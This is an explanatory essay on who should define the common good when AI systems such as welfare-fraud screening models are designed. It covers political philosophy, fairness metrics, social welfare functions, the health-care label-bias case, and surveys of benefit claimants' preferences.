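# Who Defines the Common Good in AI Design: Researchers or the Communities Affected?

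## What does it mean to build AI for the common good?

The common good is what benefits a community as a whole. Universities, companies and public agencies describe many of their artificial intelligence (AI) projects as serving it. The people who build or commission a system usually decide what that benefit is, because they choose the problem, the quantity to improve and the test of fairness. Critics hold that the people affected should at least share in these choices, including everyone the system makes decisions about or whose life it changes, whether or not they use it.

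In 2023 Amsterdam tested an algorithm that selected welfare applications for investigation, and later dropped it. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model computed a risk score from 15 facts about each application and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. An investigator could then ask for bank statements, call the applicant to a meeting or visit their home. Staff still made the final decision on every benefit, according to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that selects claims for review in Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes or out of work. Staff will make all the decisions there too, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

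Somebody has to decide whether to build an AI system at all. An office worried about incorrect applications could instead simplify the form, train its caseworkers or check a random sample.

Then there is the aim. Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer people who were entitled to their money, to keep residents from running up debts through payments they should not have received, and to keep the scheme affordable. The British department puts more stress on savings. In a written answer of October 2026, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), it listed wider Universal Credit reviews among the activities through which it hopes to save £14.6 billion by the end of 2030–31. (It also said that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. The reviews check whether a claim is accurate.)

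The office's aim affects how it should treat errors. A screening model can flag a correct application or miss an incorrect one. Lowering the threshold catches more mistakes but also sends investigators to more people who made none. With the same model and data, an office that mainly wants savings will probably set the threshold low, while one that mainly wants to leave entitled people in peace will set it high. The data can't determine how many needless home visits are justified to catch one error.

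### The common good in political philosophy

Officials who defend such an algorithm as good for the community could mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Common Good* covers the main ones.

On the simplest view, the good of a community is the sum of its members' welfare. Classical utilitarians add up everyone's pleasure, subtract their pain, and judge the right action to be the one with the largest total. Other versions give extra weight to the worst-off. An office that reasons this way assigns values to the money saved, the correct payments and the distress of people investigated who did nothing wrong, then runs the algorithm if the total is higher than for the alternatives. Philosophers in the common good tradition would not, strictly speaking, call this total the common good, because one can calculate it without considering how the members of the community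 relate to one another.

That tradition starts from the relationship between members of a community. It holds that they owe it to one another to maintain facilities that serve interests they all have, such as roads, courts, public schools, clean air and freedom of speech. They also owe one another a certain kind of concern. On this view, a judge who rules correctly but only for the salary fails to show that concern. A welfare scheme is a good example of such a facility, so the question about the algorithm is whether it helps keep the scheme going for everyone who may need it, and whether it treats applicants as fellow members. Philosophers in this tradition disagree about how to handle competing interests. Some want citizens to set aside what they want as taxpayers or claimants and think only about what they share as citizens. Others accept that groups make rival claims and look for a principle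 to divide things fairly between them, such as John Rawls's rule that inequalities must work to the greatest advantage of the least advantaged.

Other philosophers define a community's good as whatever its members settle on through a fair process. For pluralists such as Robert Dahl, that process is bargaining, in which each group presses its own interests and fair conditions give every important group real influence. Deliberative democrats ask for more than bargaining. Joshua Cohen, for example, wants citizens to offer one another reasons that the others, as equals, could be expected to accept. This rules out arguing only that a policy suits oneself or that some people count for less.

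People also disagree about what a fair procedure is for. Rousseau, among others, thought that whether a law serves the common interest doesn't depend on the vote, and that democracy is a good way to find the laws that do. If so, a carefully built formula is at least a rival way to find them. But if the common good exists only once people agree on fair terms, outsiders can't supply it by choosing a formula, however much they know.

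### AI for social good

Computer scientists more often speak of "social good" than "the common good". "AI for social good" is both a research field and a label for AI projects meant to address social problems. People have applied the label to models that predict septic shock, plan patrols against poachers and target HIV education at homeless young people.

Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2020), in *How to Design AI for Social Good*, offered a working definition of such projects. An AI project counts if its makers design, develop and deploy the system in ways that prevent, reduce or solve problems that harm human life or the natural world, or that enable "socially preferable and/or environmentally sustainable developments". From 27 successful and failed projects, they drew seven factors for designers to consider, including testing in small steps before wide release, consent from the people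 whose data a system uses, and fairness suited to the situation. They did not want the factors used as a checklist, and they accepted that AI is often not the best tool for a social problem. They left the question of who should judge the factors, and how, for later work.

That gap matters because someone has to decide what is "socially preferable." Amsterdam's algorithm probably counts under this definition, since the city meant it to prevent wrongful payments and the debts that follow. A tool that helped applicants contest investigations would also count.

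In *"Good" isn't good enough* (2019), Ben Green objects that computer scientists rely on vague notions of which parts of society are good or bad and hardly discuss what "good" involves. His main example is policing. Green's *Data Science as Political Action* (2018) points out that some researchers working under the label of social good build tools to make the police more accountable and to promote alternatives to prison, while others predict and classify crimes to help the police investigate. A term that covers both police reform and predictive policing cannot help a city choose between them. Green also describes a project at the University of Southern California whose researchers cited terrorist organisations as their motive, then published a paper on classifying gang crimes in Los Angeles using gang data from the city's police. The researchers presented it as social good, but Green writes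 that many people in the neighbourhoods that the police target with anti-gang tactics regard it as a severe harm.

Green also objects to how computer scientists pursue reform. They look for the next technical improvement to an existing institution. He compares this to a greedy algorithm, which always takes the best immediate step and so can miss a better overall solution. In the United States, many defendants must pay money to stay out of jail before trial. Some data scientists proposed replacing these payments with a score that predicts who will miss a court date or face a new arrest. Another reform would end both the payments and detention before trial. A researcher who asks only how to score defendants more accurately has ruled out that second reform, perhaps without noticing.

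The charge of vagueness is easy to overstate, because it applies more to the field's name than to any particular project. "Health" is a vague term too, yet hospitals can work toward it, and an AI project can state its aim exactly even if the field's name is loose. Green himself names an exception, the research group Mechanism Design for Social Good, which set out to improve access to opportunity for people who have historically had little of it. He wants competing definitions of "good" stated openly rather than one official definition. Even so, a project that uses the name still has to say who gains and who loses.

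### Two positions

Green presented his paper at a workshop at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. The workshop also held a panel, *Towards a Social Good*, whose organisers asked who defines social good.

One answer is that experts should define the common good, as long as they do it explicitly. They decide what counts as welfare, write it as a formula that combines everyone's benefits (which economists call a social welfare function) and build the system to maximise it. *Envisioning Communities* (Bondi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) rejects this approach but explains that scientists like it because it turns a moral decision into maximising an objective function, a kind of problem they know how to solve. The paper quotes researchers in social choice, the study of collective decisions, who favour adding up utility because it is efficient, treats people equally and gives nobody a reason to misreport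 their preferences.

Relying on experts has other advantages. If a developer writes into the code that one needless investigation is as bad as 500 euros of wrongful payments, a claimants' group can find that number and dispute it, which it cannot do with a caseworker's hunch. A formula can also account for people who would never come to a meeting, such as an applicant with two jobs or someone who does not yet know they will need benefits next year.

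The other answer is that the people who live with a system should judge whether it does good. Bondi and colleagues argue that no single set of rules is enough, because so much depends on context, and that maximising total welfare tends to favour the majority. One of their examples is the COVID-19 contact-tracing app, which promised a large gain for public health but threatened privacy. The choice that produces the most welfare depends on which liberties people value most and which they would give up, and some groups stand to lose more than others. Bondi and colleagues propose capabilities as the standard, meaning the real opportunities people have to live in ways they have reason to value, and they leave each community to decide which opportunities matter.

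In practice, the two positions overlap considerably. A researcher can ask claimants how bad a needless home visit is and put their answer into the formula. Bondi and colleagues chose capabilities before any community had asked for them, and they admit that reconciling several viewpoints within a community is a problem. The positions differ on who should make the final decision when the affected people disagree with the formula. Anyone who thinks the common good is something to discover can reasonably leave that decision to whoever discovers it most reliably, but on the view that people create the common good by agreeing, even a very good expert has no claim to make it.

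### Participatory design

In participatory design, the people who will use a system or be affected by it share in the decisions. Bondi and colleagues want community members to be partners throughout a project, not just reviewers at the end. Co-design is the part of participatory design in which affected people and developers build or revise the system together.

The practice has its roots in Scandinavian workplaces of the 1970s, where researchers such as the Norwegian computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with trade unions to give workers a say in the computer systems employers were introducing. Unions assume that workers and managers want partly different things, and they have bargaining power. Deliberative democracy contributed a different expectation, that people will give reasons others can accept and may change their own minds. The capabilities approach, from ethics and development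 economics, added a concern with what people are actually able to do. Bondi and colleagues also draw on critics of colonialism in AI, who call for co-design with communities and for solidarity rather than benevolence.

A process can satisfy one of these traditions without satisfying another. When a city invites benefit applicants to discuss an algorithm, they may get the conversation that deliberative democrats want, but they seldom have an organization like a union to back them.

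### Three fairness metrics

Whoever makes the design decisions, developers usually use fairness metrics, computed from a system's decisions, to check how it treats different groups. In a hypothetical example, a welfare office screens 200 applications, 100 from group A and 100 from group B, and either passes each one for payment or flags it for investigation.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
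| Correct applications | 80 | 60 |
| of these, passed | 72 | 54 |
| of these, flagged | 8 | 6 |
| Incorrect applications | 20 | 40 |
| of these, passed | 4 | 8 |
| of these, flagged | 16 | 32 |
| All applications passed | 76 | 62 |

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal approval rates across groups. If passing counts as approval, the office approves 76% of group A and 62% of group B, so it does not meet this requirement.

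Equal opportunity requires that qualified people be approved at the same rate in each group. Here, the qualified are the people with correct applications. The office approves 72 of 80 of them in group A and 54 of 60 in group B. Both rates are 90%, so the office meets this standard.

The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that a system wrongly marks as positive, and "positive" can mean either outcome. In fraud detection it means flagged, so the rate is the share of correct applications that the office flags, which is 8 of 80 and 6 of 60, or 10% in each group. Since the office flags every correct application that it does not pass, this rate is 100% minus the equal-opportunity figure, and the two metrics always agree here on whether the groups are treated equally. In lending or hiring, "positive" normally means approved, so the rate is the share of unqualified people who are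 approved. In the table that would be 4 of 20 and 8 of 40, or 20% in each group. Readers of a fairness report therefore need to check which outcome it counts as positive.

The same 200 decisions are therefore fair by one standard and unfair by another. Let *q* be the share of correct applications in a group, *a* the pass rate among correct applications and *b* the pass rate among incorrect ones. The group's overall pass rate is *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*. When *a* and *b* are the same for both groups, the overall rates differ by the difference in *q* multiplied by (*a* − *b*), which here is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 percentage points. The gap disappears only if the groups have equal shares of correct applications, or if *a* equals *b*, in which case the screening is no better than random selection.

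The office could make the approval rates match, but either way it would make new mistakes. To raise group B's rate to 76, it would have to pass 14 more applications. Only six of the applications it flagged in that group are correct, so it would pass at least eight incorrect ones. To lower group A's rate to 62, it would have to flag 14 more applications. Only four of the applications it passed in that group are incorrect, so at least ten more people with correct applications would face an investigation.

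That calculation counts against demographic parity only if the office knows which applications are correct. In Amsterdam the labels came from past investigations, and Lighthouse Reports raised the possibility that caseworkers had wrongly labelled non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. If something similar happened to group B, some of its 40 applications labelled incorrect were actually correct, and the 90% rates only appear equal. Demographic parity does not depend on those labels, so it is worth considering when nobody trusts the records.

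All of these metrics compare one group with another, and none limits the total harm. An office that flagged every application would treat both groups identically on every measure here, but it would investigate 140 people whose applications were correct.

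## How does a researcher's idea of welfare get into a system?

Researchers who want a system to do good have to give the computer something to maximise. Economists have long used social welfare functions for this. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, want developers to use them wherever a system affects people's lives. They argue that such a system usually decides who gets something scarce, such as a loan, a job or a place on a course, and that a developer who thinks only about good predictions can lose sight of this.

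One of their examples is a school with money for extra help before a graduation exam. The school trains a model on past students to predict which students the help will work for, then picks the most promising candidates. This should produce a lot of passes. But the school has not considered who gets the help, or how much difference a pass would make to each student. Some of the chosen students may turn the help down, and others may have learned to look like good candidates.

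### The formula

Rosenfeld and Xu use a common form of the social welfare function:

welfare(π; *w*) = E[*w*(*x*) · *u*(*x*, *y*; π)]

In an office that screens benefit applications, the symbols could mean the following.

- *x* is what the office knows about an applicant, such as the 15 facts that Amsterdam's model used.
- *y* is the label, the thing the model tries to predict. Here it is whether the application is correct.
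- π is the policy, the rule for who gets what. Here it determines which applications go to an investigator, usually on the strength of the model's prediction.
- *u* is the utility, or how well that person fares under the policy.
- *w* is the welfare weight, or how much that person's utility counts.
- E is the average over the whole population.

To score a policy, the office works out each person's utility, multiplies it by that person's weight and averages the results. It then picks the policy with the highest score. Economists say that a "social planner", a real or imaginary body that represents society's preferences, chooses the weights.

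Suppose a city can fund one of two policies. Policy A gives 90 units of benefit to a better-off group and 10 to a poorer one, while policy B gives 40 to each. If the city weights both groups equally, it chooses A, by 100 to 80. If it counts the poorer group's benefit double, A scores 90 + 2 × 10 = 110 and B scores 40 + 2 × 40 = 120, so it chooses B. If *w* is the weight on the poorer group's benefit, the policies tie when 90 + 10*w* = 40 + 40*w*, which gives a weight of about 1.67, and B wins at any higher weight. Two councillors who favour weights of 2 and 5 don't need to settle their difference, because both would choose B.

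Weights are only one way to favour the worse-off. Rosenfeld and Xu list other welfare functions, some of which need no weights. The table applies three of them to the same two policies, treating each group as one person.

| Welfare function | Policy A | Policy B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, equal weights | 100 | 80 | A |
| Sum, poorer group counted double | 110 | 120 | B |
| Average, minus 0.01 times the variance | 34 | 40 | B |
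| Nash: the benefits multiplied, then the square root | 30 | 40 | B |
| Rawlsian: the lowest benefit only | 10 | 40 | B |

The penalty of 0.01 in the third row is arbitrary, and any penalty below 0.00625 would result in policy A again. So a researcher who avoids weights still has to choose a function, and perhaps a number in it.

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) applies weights to pluralistic alignment, which tries to fit an AI model to people who want different things. It proves that a developer who maximises average utility can leave a subgroup's needs unmet even when the budget would cover everyone's, and that suitable weights can fix this. In the same analysis, however, the weights stop affecting the developer's choice once the welfare function puts enough emphasis on the worst-off. Working out whose interests a system favours therefore requires looking at the whole welfare function,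 not just the weights.

The utilities need checking too. Because the formula multiplies *w* by *u*, doubling a group's weight has the same effect as doubling the estimate of how much each person in it benefits. If the 90 and the 10 were pounds, an analyst could reasonably say that a pound does more for someone with little money, adjust the figures, and arrive at policy B with equal weights. The analyst would be right to report that everyone counted equally, but the adjustment to *u* would still be a value judgement.

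Researchers sometimes choose equal weights because they are easy to work with. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) studies how to distribute help under differential privacy, a technique that limits how far any one person's data can change a result. The Nash and Rawlsian functions are hard to use here because one person with a welfare of zero brings the whole score to zero. The researchers started with a plain sum, which is far less sensitive to any one person's welfare. They acknowledge that it rates a world where half the people have 1 and half have 0 as highly as one where everybody has 0.5. This is a sensible starting point for research, but if a housing office adopted the method unchanged, its tenants would live with a view of fairness that researchers chose partly because it made the mathematics manageable.

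### Accuracy is already a welfare function

Many developers never write down a welfare function and just train a model to be right as often as possible. Rosenfeld and Xu point out that these developers are still using one. If *u* is 1 when the prediction about a person is right and 0 when it is wrong, and everyone has a weight of 1, the welfare formula becomes the formula for accuracy.

A developer who maximises accuracy is acting as if people benefit from correct predictions about them, everyone benefits equally, nothing else about the outcome matters, and everyone counts the same. The first assumption is reasonable for patients waiting for a diagnosis, but it fits benefit screening badly, because an applicant who hid some income gains nothing when the office correctly flags the application, except perhaps a smaller debt later.

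Equal benefit is just as doubtful. The hypothetical office that screened 200 applications got 174 decisions right, an accuracy of 87%. Its 26 errors were 14 correct applications flagged and 12 incorrect ones passed, and accuracy counts them all equally. If a needless investigation is *c* times as bad as a missed mistake, the harm from screening is 14*c* + 12. Paying everyone without checking would miss all 60 incorrect applications, for a harm of 60, so screening is better only if *c* is below about 3.4. Paying everyone would be just 70% accurate, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would choose screening, even in a city whose residents thought a needless investigation five times as bad as a missed mistake.

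One fix is to weight each correct prediction by its value to the person concerned. Rosenfeld and Xu argue that people know this value but the developer does not, so anyone who would gain from a higher value has a reason to exaggerate. More data of the usual kind can't solve this problem.

### Choosing what to predict

A planner who changes the label *y*, the outcome to be predicted, in effect changes the goal, even though the label looks like the most technical part of the formula. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026), which analyses how planners distribute limited resources, says that the outcome and the utility function "together encode the social planner's objective".

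The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. The algorithm affected millions of people. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for enrolment automatically. For those between the 55th and 97th, their own doctors decided whether to enrol them.

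The developers had to decide what the score should predict, and they chose the patient's medical costs over the following year. This was reasonable because sick people generally cost more, insurers already have the figures, and one purpose of the programme was to save money. The developers also left race out of the inputs. By their own measure the algorithm worked well, since Black and white patients with the same score had about the same costs the following year.

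Obermeyer and colleagues found, however, that Black patients at the 97th percentile were sicker, with 4.8 chronic conditions on average compared with 3.8 for white patients. Because Black patients had less access to care, they cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions. When the researchers simulated a selection in which Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill, the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

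In another experiment, they trained three models that differed only in the label. The table shows what each model's top 3% of patients accounted for.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
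| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting the label it was trained on, and all three labels were defensible. But the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled from the first model to the last. Nobody had given Black patients a lower welfare weight, so an auditor who checked only *w* would have found nothing wrong. With cost as the label, a patient's illness counted for as much as the health system was likely to spend on it, and the system spent less on Black patients.

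Human review corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of enrolled patients, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled people at random within each band of scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised that share to 26.9%.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias on its own data from 3.7 million patients. When it worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score fell by 84%. This counts in favour of experts, because a patient could hardly have discovered a problem that showed up only when somebody compared scores, bills and laboratory results for thousands of people. But experts had also chosen the original label, and predicting cost was normal across the industry.

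Even illness is a stand-in for what the score should measure. According to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, which returns to the same case, the score should identify the patients who would benefit most from extra care. Health systems assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs, but a nurse may sometimes be able to do more for someone moderately ill than for someone whose disease is far advanced. Whether the extra care should then go to the sicker patient or to the one who would gain more is an ethical question, and anyone who changed the label again would only be answering it without saying so.

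### The case for writing the values down

A system can have welfare weights even if its developers refuse to choose them. In *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification*, Hu and Chen (2018) showed how to work backwards from a classifier, a model that sorts people into categories, to welfare weights under which its decisions would be the best possible. Their main application was loans. Suppose a loan would do twice as much good for a poor applicant as for a rich one, and a bank's classifier gives the two the same score. The bank is then acting as if the rich applicant's welfare counted twice as much as the poor applicant's. The bank may never have thought about this, and its customers haven't had a chance to object. If every system has weights of some kind, it is better for developers to write them down.

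Rosenfeld and Xu suggest working backwards in this way to check whether a policy serves the goals its makers announced. A city that says it puts poor residents first but picks policy A over policy B has acted as if a benefit to them counted less than 1.67 times as much as the same benefit to others. But one decision is consistent with a range of weights, and that range depends on the auditor's assumptions about utility. The city might also have misjudged what policy B would achieve. Still, the council would have to explain its choice, which a statement of good intentions doesn't usually require.

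A welfare function also measures how much people gain or lose. Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, give this as a main advantage over metrics that compare groups. An office that flags every application passes the common fairness metrics, but a welfare function that counts needless investigations as a harm would score it very low. The office also doesn't have to decide in advance which groups to protect. If the function gives extra weight to anyone who is badly off, it covers people who aren't in any listed group.

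Chen and Hooker describe how a bank might build an idea of welfare into its mortgage decisions. The bank first specifies the decision, the people affected, its goals and the limits on its budget and risk. The people affected could include applicants, shareholders and the wider community, but Chen and Hooker count only applicants for simplicity. The bank then defines utility, perhaps so that a loan counts for more when the applicant has less money, and chooses a welfare function. It can train a model to predict repayment and then use the welfare function to decide on loans, or it can include welfare in the training by having the model minimise prediction error minus λ times welfare. λ sets how much accuracy the bank will give up for a better distribution of benefits. The bank may end up lending to some disadvantaged applicants who are slightly more likely to default, and anyone who sees the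 function can find out why it made those loans.

The same scale works for options that don't use AI. An office can score a simpler application form, a random check and a screening model with one set of utilities and weights, and may find that the form scores highest. No fairness metric allows that comparison, because a form makes no predictions. This seems the best reason to use a welfare function in a public agency, where the first decision is whether to build anything.

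### When parity and welfare disagree

More often, developers who worry about fairness keep accuracy as the goal and add a parity constraint, a limit on how far some fairness metric may differ between groups. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, proved that making this limit stricter can leave both groups worse off.

They studied support vector machines, which separate the data with a straight boundary and give everyone on one side a positive decision, such as a loan. They measured a group's welfare by the share of its members who got the positive decision. The number ε is the largest disparity the developer will accept, so lowering it makes the constraint stricter.

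When the developer lowers ε, the decision boundary shifts. A small shift may leave every applicant's decision unchanged, yet the model fits its training data less well and the developer can still announce a fairer system. A larger shift changes some decisions, and applicants can lose loans as easily as gain them. In a hypothetical example, a bank goes from approving 60% of group A and 50% of group B to approving 48% and 45%. The gap narrows from ten points to three, but both groups get fewer loans.

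A developer who always prefers the smaller gap would choose the second outcome. That choice violates the Pareto principle, a basic rule of welfare economics that a planner should not reject an option everyone prefers. Hu and Chen also tested this on Adult, a standard dataset, with women and men as the two groups. As they tightened the constraint, each group's welfare rose and fell irregularly, and some stricter settings left at least one group worse off than looser settings did, without benefiting the other.

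How much this should worry a bank depends partly on what it counts as a benefit. Hu and Chen count every positive decision as a gain, but a mortgage may leave a family worse off if they can't repay it. Similarly, Amsterdam wanted to prevent wrongful payments partly because they leave residents in debt. Hu and Chen's constraint is also a proxy for parity, which researchers use because exact parity is hard to optimise, and a single dataset can't show how common the problem is. But their proof does show that narrowing the gap between two groups doesn't necessarily help the worse-off group. Someone might still accept a loss to both groups for the sake of equality. Hu and Chen agree that a sum of utilities can leave out reasons to limit inequality, but they want developers to state those reasons.

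Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, asked whether concern for welfare could ever justify the usual parity constraints. They imagined a designer behind a "veil of ignorance", who must choose a policy before learning which group she will belong to. If she dislikes risk, she will also dislike inequality, because she might be in the worse-off group. One way to express this is to add the square roots of the groups' utilities. Utilities of 2 and 2 have the same sum as utilities of 1 and 3, but the equal pair scores 2.83 and the unequal pair 2.73.

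Liang and Lu's main example is medical treatment for two groups of equal size, where the designer knows only which group each patient belongs to. In group 1, 80 of the 100 people need treatment, and in group 0, 20 of the 100 do. (They prove the result for any majority.) If a patient's utility is 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one, the designer behind the veil treats everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0. She gets 80% of decisions right in each group.

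Equalised odds is a further constraint, under which patients with the same need must have the same chance of treatment whatever their group. Since the designer can't tell who is ill, she can satisfy it only by giving all 200 people the same chance. Whatever that chance is, she gets half of the decisions right overall. If she tosses a coin for each patient, about 50 sick people go untreated, compared with 20 under her first policy.

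All 20 of those people were in group 0, though, and a sick person in group 0 would have good reason to complain that a sick person in group 1 got treatment. The welfare calculation doesn't address this complaint, because it is based on each group's average outcome. The coin toss does address it, but leaves many more patients untreated. In a real hospital, it would probably be best to examine people before deciding, which reduces the conflict by giving the designer better information than group membership.

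Liang and Lu prove that the conflict is general. If one designer maximises accuracy under one of four common parity constraints and another maximises welfare from behind the veil, there is always some population for which they will choose differently. They can agree for other populations. If 80% of both groups needed treatment, for example, treating everyone would satisfy both designers. Liang and Lu conclude that defenders of parity constraints need some justification other than this kind of welfare, not that the constraints are a mistake.

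They also offer a formula that covers both approaches, in which the designer maximises a benefit minus a penalty for unfairness. Someone has to choose the penalty. An infinite penalty for any breach gives a parity constraint, and a particular gradual penalty gives the welfare function.

### Who may choose *u* and *w*?

Rosenfeld and Xu leave the weights to the social planner, who could be a company's management or a government. They write that people who design systems should "carefully avoid coercing our own beliefs" and should build tools with which policymakers can carry out their own policies. This is a good division of labour when an elected council has debated the weights in public. In the health-care case, however, the developers had already set much of the policy by choosing the label, before any patient received a score. And when the planner is hypothetical, a researcher has to decide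 what weights the planner would choose. Rosenfeld and Xu themselves list the need for a central planner among the standard criticisms of welfare economics.

Hu and Chen note that economists have inferred weights from existing policies, derived them from theories of justice, and estimated them from surveys and experiments. These methods can produce different weights. Weights inferred from today's benefit rules will reproduce today's treatment of claimants, which may be what is in dispute. A survey of all residents would mostly record the views of people whom no investigator will ever visit. A city could let residents vote on the weights, but it would still have to decide who votes and how to combine their votes.

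Utility is harder to delegate than the weights. An elected government can claim a mandate to put poor residents first, but not to decide how frightening a home visit is. People who have had a home visit know far more about that than the official who fills in the number. Both they and the official who has to meet a savings target have an interest in the answer.

The calculation is the same whoever supplies the figures. If Amsterdam's council, a software company and a claimants' union each chose *u* and *w* for the screening algorithm, they could get three different policies, each the best according to the figures that produced it. The formula does not determine which of them has the right to choose.

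## Why object to researchers deciding what is good for others?

A claimants' union could have three reasons for refusing to let a software company set the weights in a screening algorithm. The company may be wrong about what claimants want. Even if it is correct, it may have no right to decide for them. Researchers may also have habitually left out local facts that anyone would need to judge the system. A good questionnaire could correct the company's mistakes about claimants, but it would not give the company a right to decide. Similarly, researchers could start including local facts without giving anyone else a vote.

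### Do outsiders know what claimants want?

When a welfare office lets AI decide applications, applicants may get their money sooner, but the system may wrongly reject more of them. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use*, asked 3,249 people in the US and the UK how they would weigh that trade-off. They compared people who claim benefits with people who don't, and tested how well each group understood the other.

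A February 2022 survey covered 987 Americans who matched the population in age, sex and ethnicity. About a fifth claimed benefits. Each participant judged 36 cases in which staff would take eight weeks to decide an application, while an AI program would be one to six weeks faster and make 5% to 30% more wrongful rejections. They answered on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program). About half answered from their own position, and the rest took the position of the other group, claimants as non-claimants and vice versa.

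That September the researchers ran a similar study with 1,462 people in the UK, 48% of whom received Universal Credit. This time, participants who took the other group's position earned an extra 3p for each answer within five points of that group's real average.

Claimants were on average less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide, by 5.9 points in the US and 5.7 in the UK. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points in the US and 4.2 in the UK. Claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points in the US, but in the UK their estimate was off by only 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance.

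Setting claimants' own average at zero in each country makes these results easier to compare.

| Who answered | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants, for themselves | 0 | 0 |
| Non-claimants, as claimants | +6.4 | +4.2 |
| Non-claimants, for themselves | +5.9 | +5.7 |
| Claimants, as non-claimants | +1.1 | +4.8 |

American non-claimants gave almost the same answers whether they imagined themselves or someone else in their city applying. British non-claimants, guessing the claimants' view with money at stake, moved 1.5 of the 5.7 points that separated the two groups. British claimants moved 4.8 points when guessing the non-claimants' view. Non-claimants who had claimed other benefits, knew a claimant or expected to claim soon were not detectably better at guessing.

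*False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2024), an earlier version of the work, covered the same two studies with the same figures. In it, Dong and colleagues wrote that non-claimants showed no insight into claimants' preferences. The published article says only that claimants' estimates were closer to the truth. The milder claim fits the results better, because in the US the two groups made errors of similar size, and the sample included too few claimants to measure their errors precisely.

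The gaps are modest, since six points on a 100-point scale is much less than the usual difference between two people. When the AI was as fast and accurate as staff, British answers averaged 45.4 with a standard deviation of 28.7, so many claimants must have been keener on AI than the typical non-claimant. The choices were also hypothetical, and all the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, so claimants who are rarely online had little chance of being included.

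The wording may account for part of the gap between the groups' own preferences. In the American study, people in the claimant's position read "You are applying for a social benefit", while those in the taxpayer's position read about someone else applying. People may be more cautious about their own applications. This difference in wording doesn't affect the 6.4-point error, which compares claimants and non-claimants who had both read that they were applying.

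Even a modest gap between the views of benefit claimants and everyone else can mislead an office that relies on public opinion. If a fifth of the population claims benefits, the overall American average is about 4.7 points above the claimants' average and only 1.2 below everyone else's. An office that tuned its system to that average would mostly be following the views of people who do not claim benefits.

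A third study, in December 2024, makes it harder to say what claimants object to. Dong and colleagues asked 800 Americans, half of them claimants, to choose between two AI programs 30 times. Participants were told about a human service that took 40 working days and wrongly rejected 30% of applicants, but they could not choose it. Cutting the wait from 40 days to 20 made non-claimants 19 percentage points more likely to choose a program, but claimants only 11 points more likely. Raising wrongful rejections from 30% to 45% made non-claimants 64 points less likely to choose a program and claimants 58 points less likely.

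Claimants cared about half as much about speed as non-claimants did, and slightly less about accuracy. Non-claimants overestimated how much both mattered to claimants. If claimants had just answered more carelessly, the effects of speed and accuracy on their answers should have shrunk by about the same proportion, and they didn't. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may give priority to other things that non-claimants don't recognise. Telling some of the British participants that claimants would have the right to appeal to a human did not detectably change the participants' preferences, though that right seems an obvious candidate for one of these priorities.

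These studies compare claimants with the general public, and the people who design AI systems may guess better or worse than the public does. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers worldwide and compared their answers with earlier surveys of the British public. Both groups chose the same top three harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They differed much more about benefits. Some 87% of the researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public. Fewer than 1% of the researchers, but 36% of the public, thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives.

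*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) found that 31% of 76 people who research or develop AI thought companies should be free to train models on public data without the copyright holders' consent, compared with only 4% of 212 members of the public. The sample is small, and Loakman and Lin recruited it through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts.

Developers who disagree with the public may still know that it objects. Loakman and Lin suggest another explanation for the disagreement, that easy access to data helps practitioners' careers. But optimism can affect what a team finds out, because researchers who take a system's benefits for granted have less reason to ask claimants whether they want it at all.

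### Would a good survey be enough?

If outsiders guess badly at what claimants prefer, they can ask them. Dong and colleagues learned the preferences of hundreds of claimants by paying each participant less than £2. A welfare office could do the same and put the answers into its formula without involving claimants in the design. Dong and colleagues allow for this, since they want developers either to involve claimants in co-design or to find technical ways of taking their preferences into account. The Max Planck Society's press release about the research, *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), puts more weight on participation.

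A survey can only collect answers to the questions its designers thought to ask. Participants in these studies could weigh speed against wrongful rejections, but could not say they would rather have a shorter form. This is a reason to interview claimants before writing the questionnaire, and perhaps to let some of them help write it, but it doesn't show that they must share in the final decision. If researchers' ignorance is the only objection, co-design is one research method among several, and an office can reasonably choose whichever gives the best information for the money.

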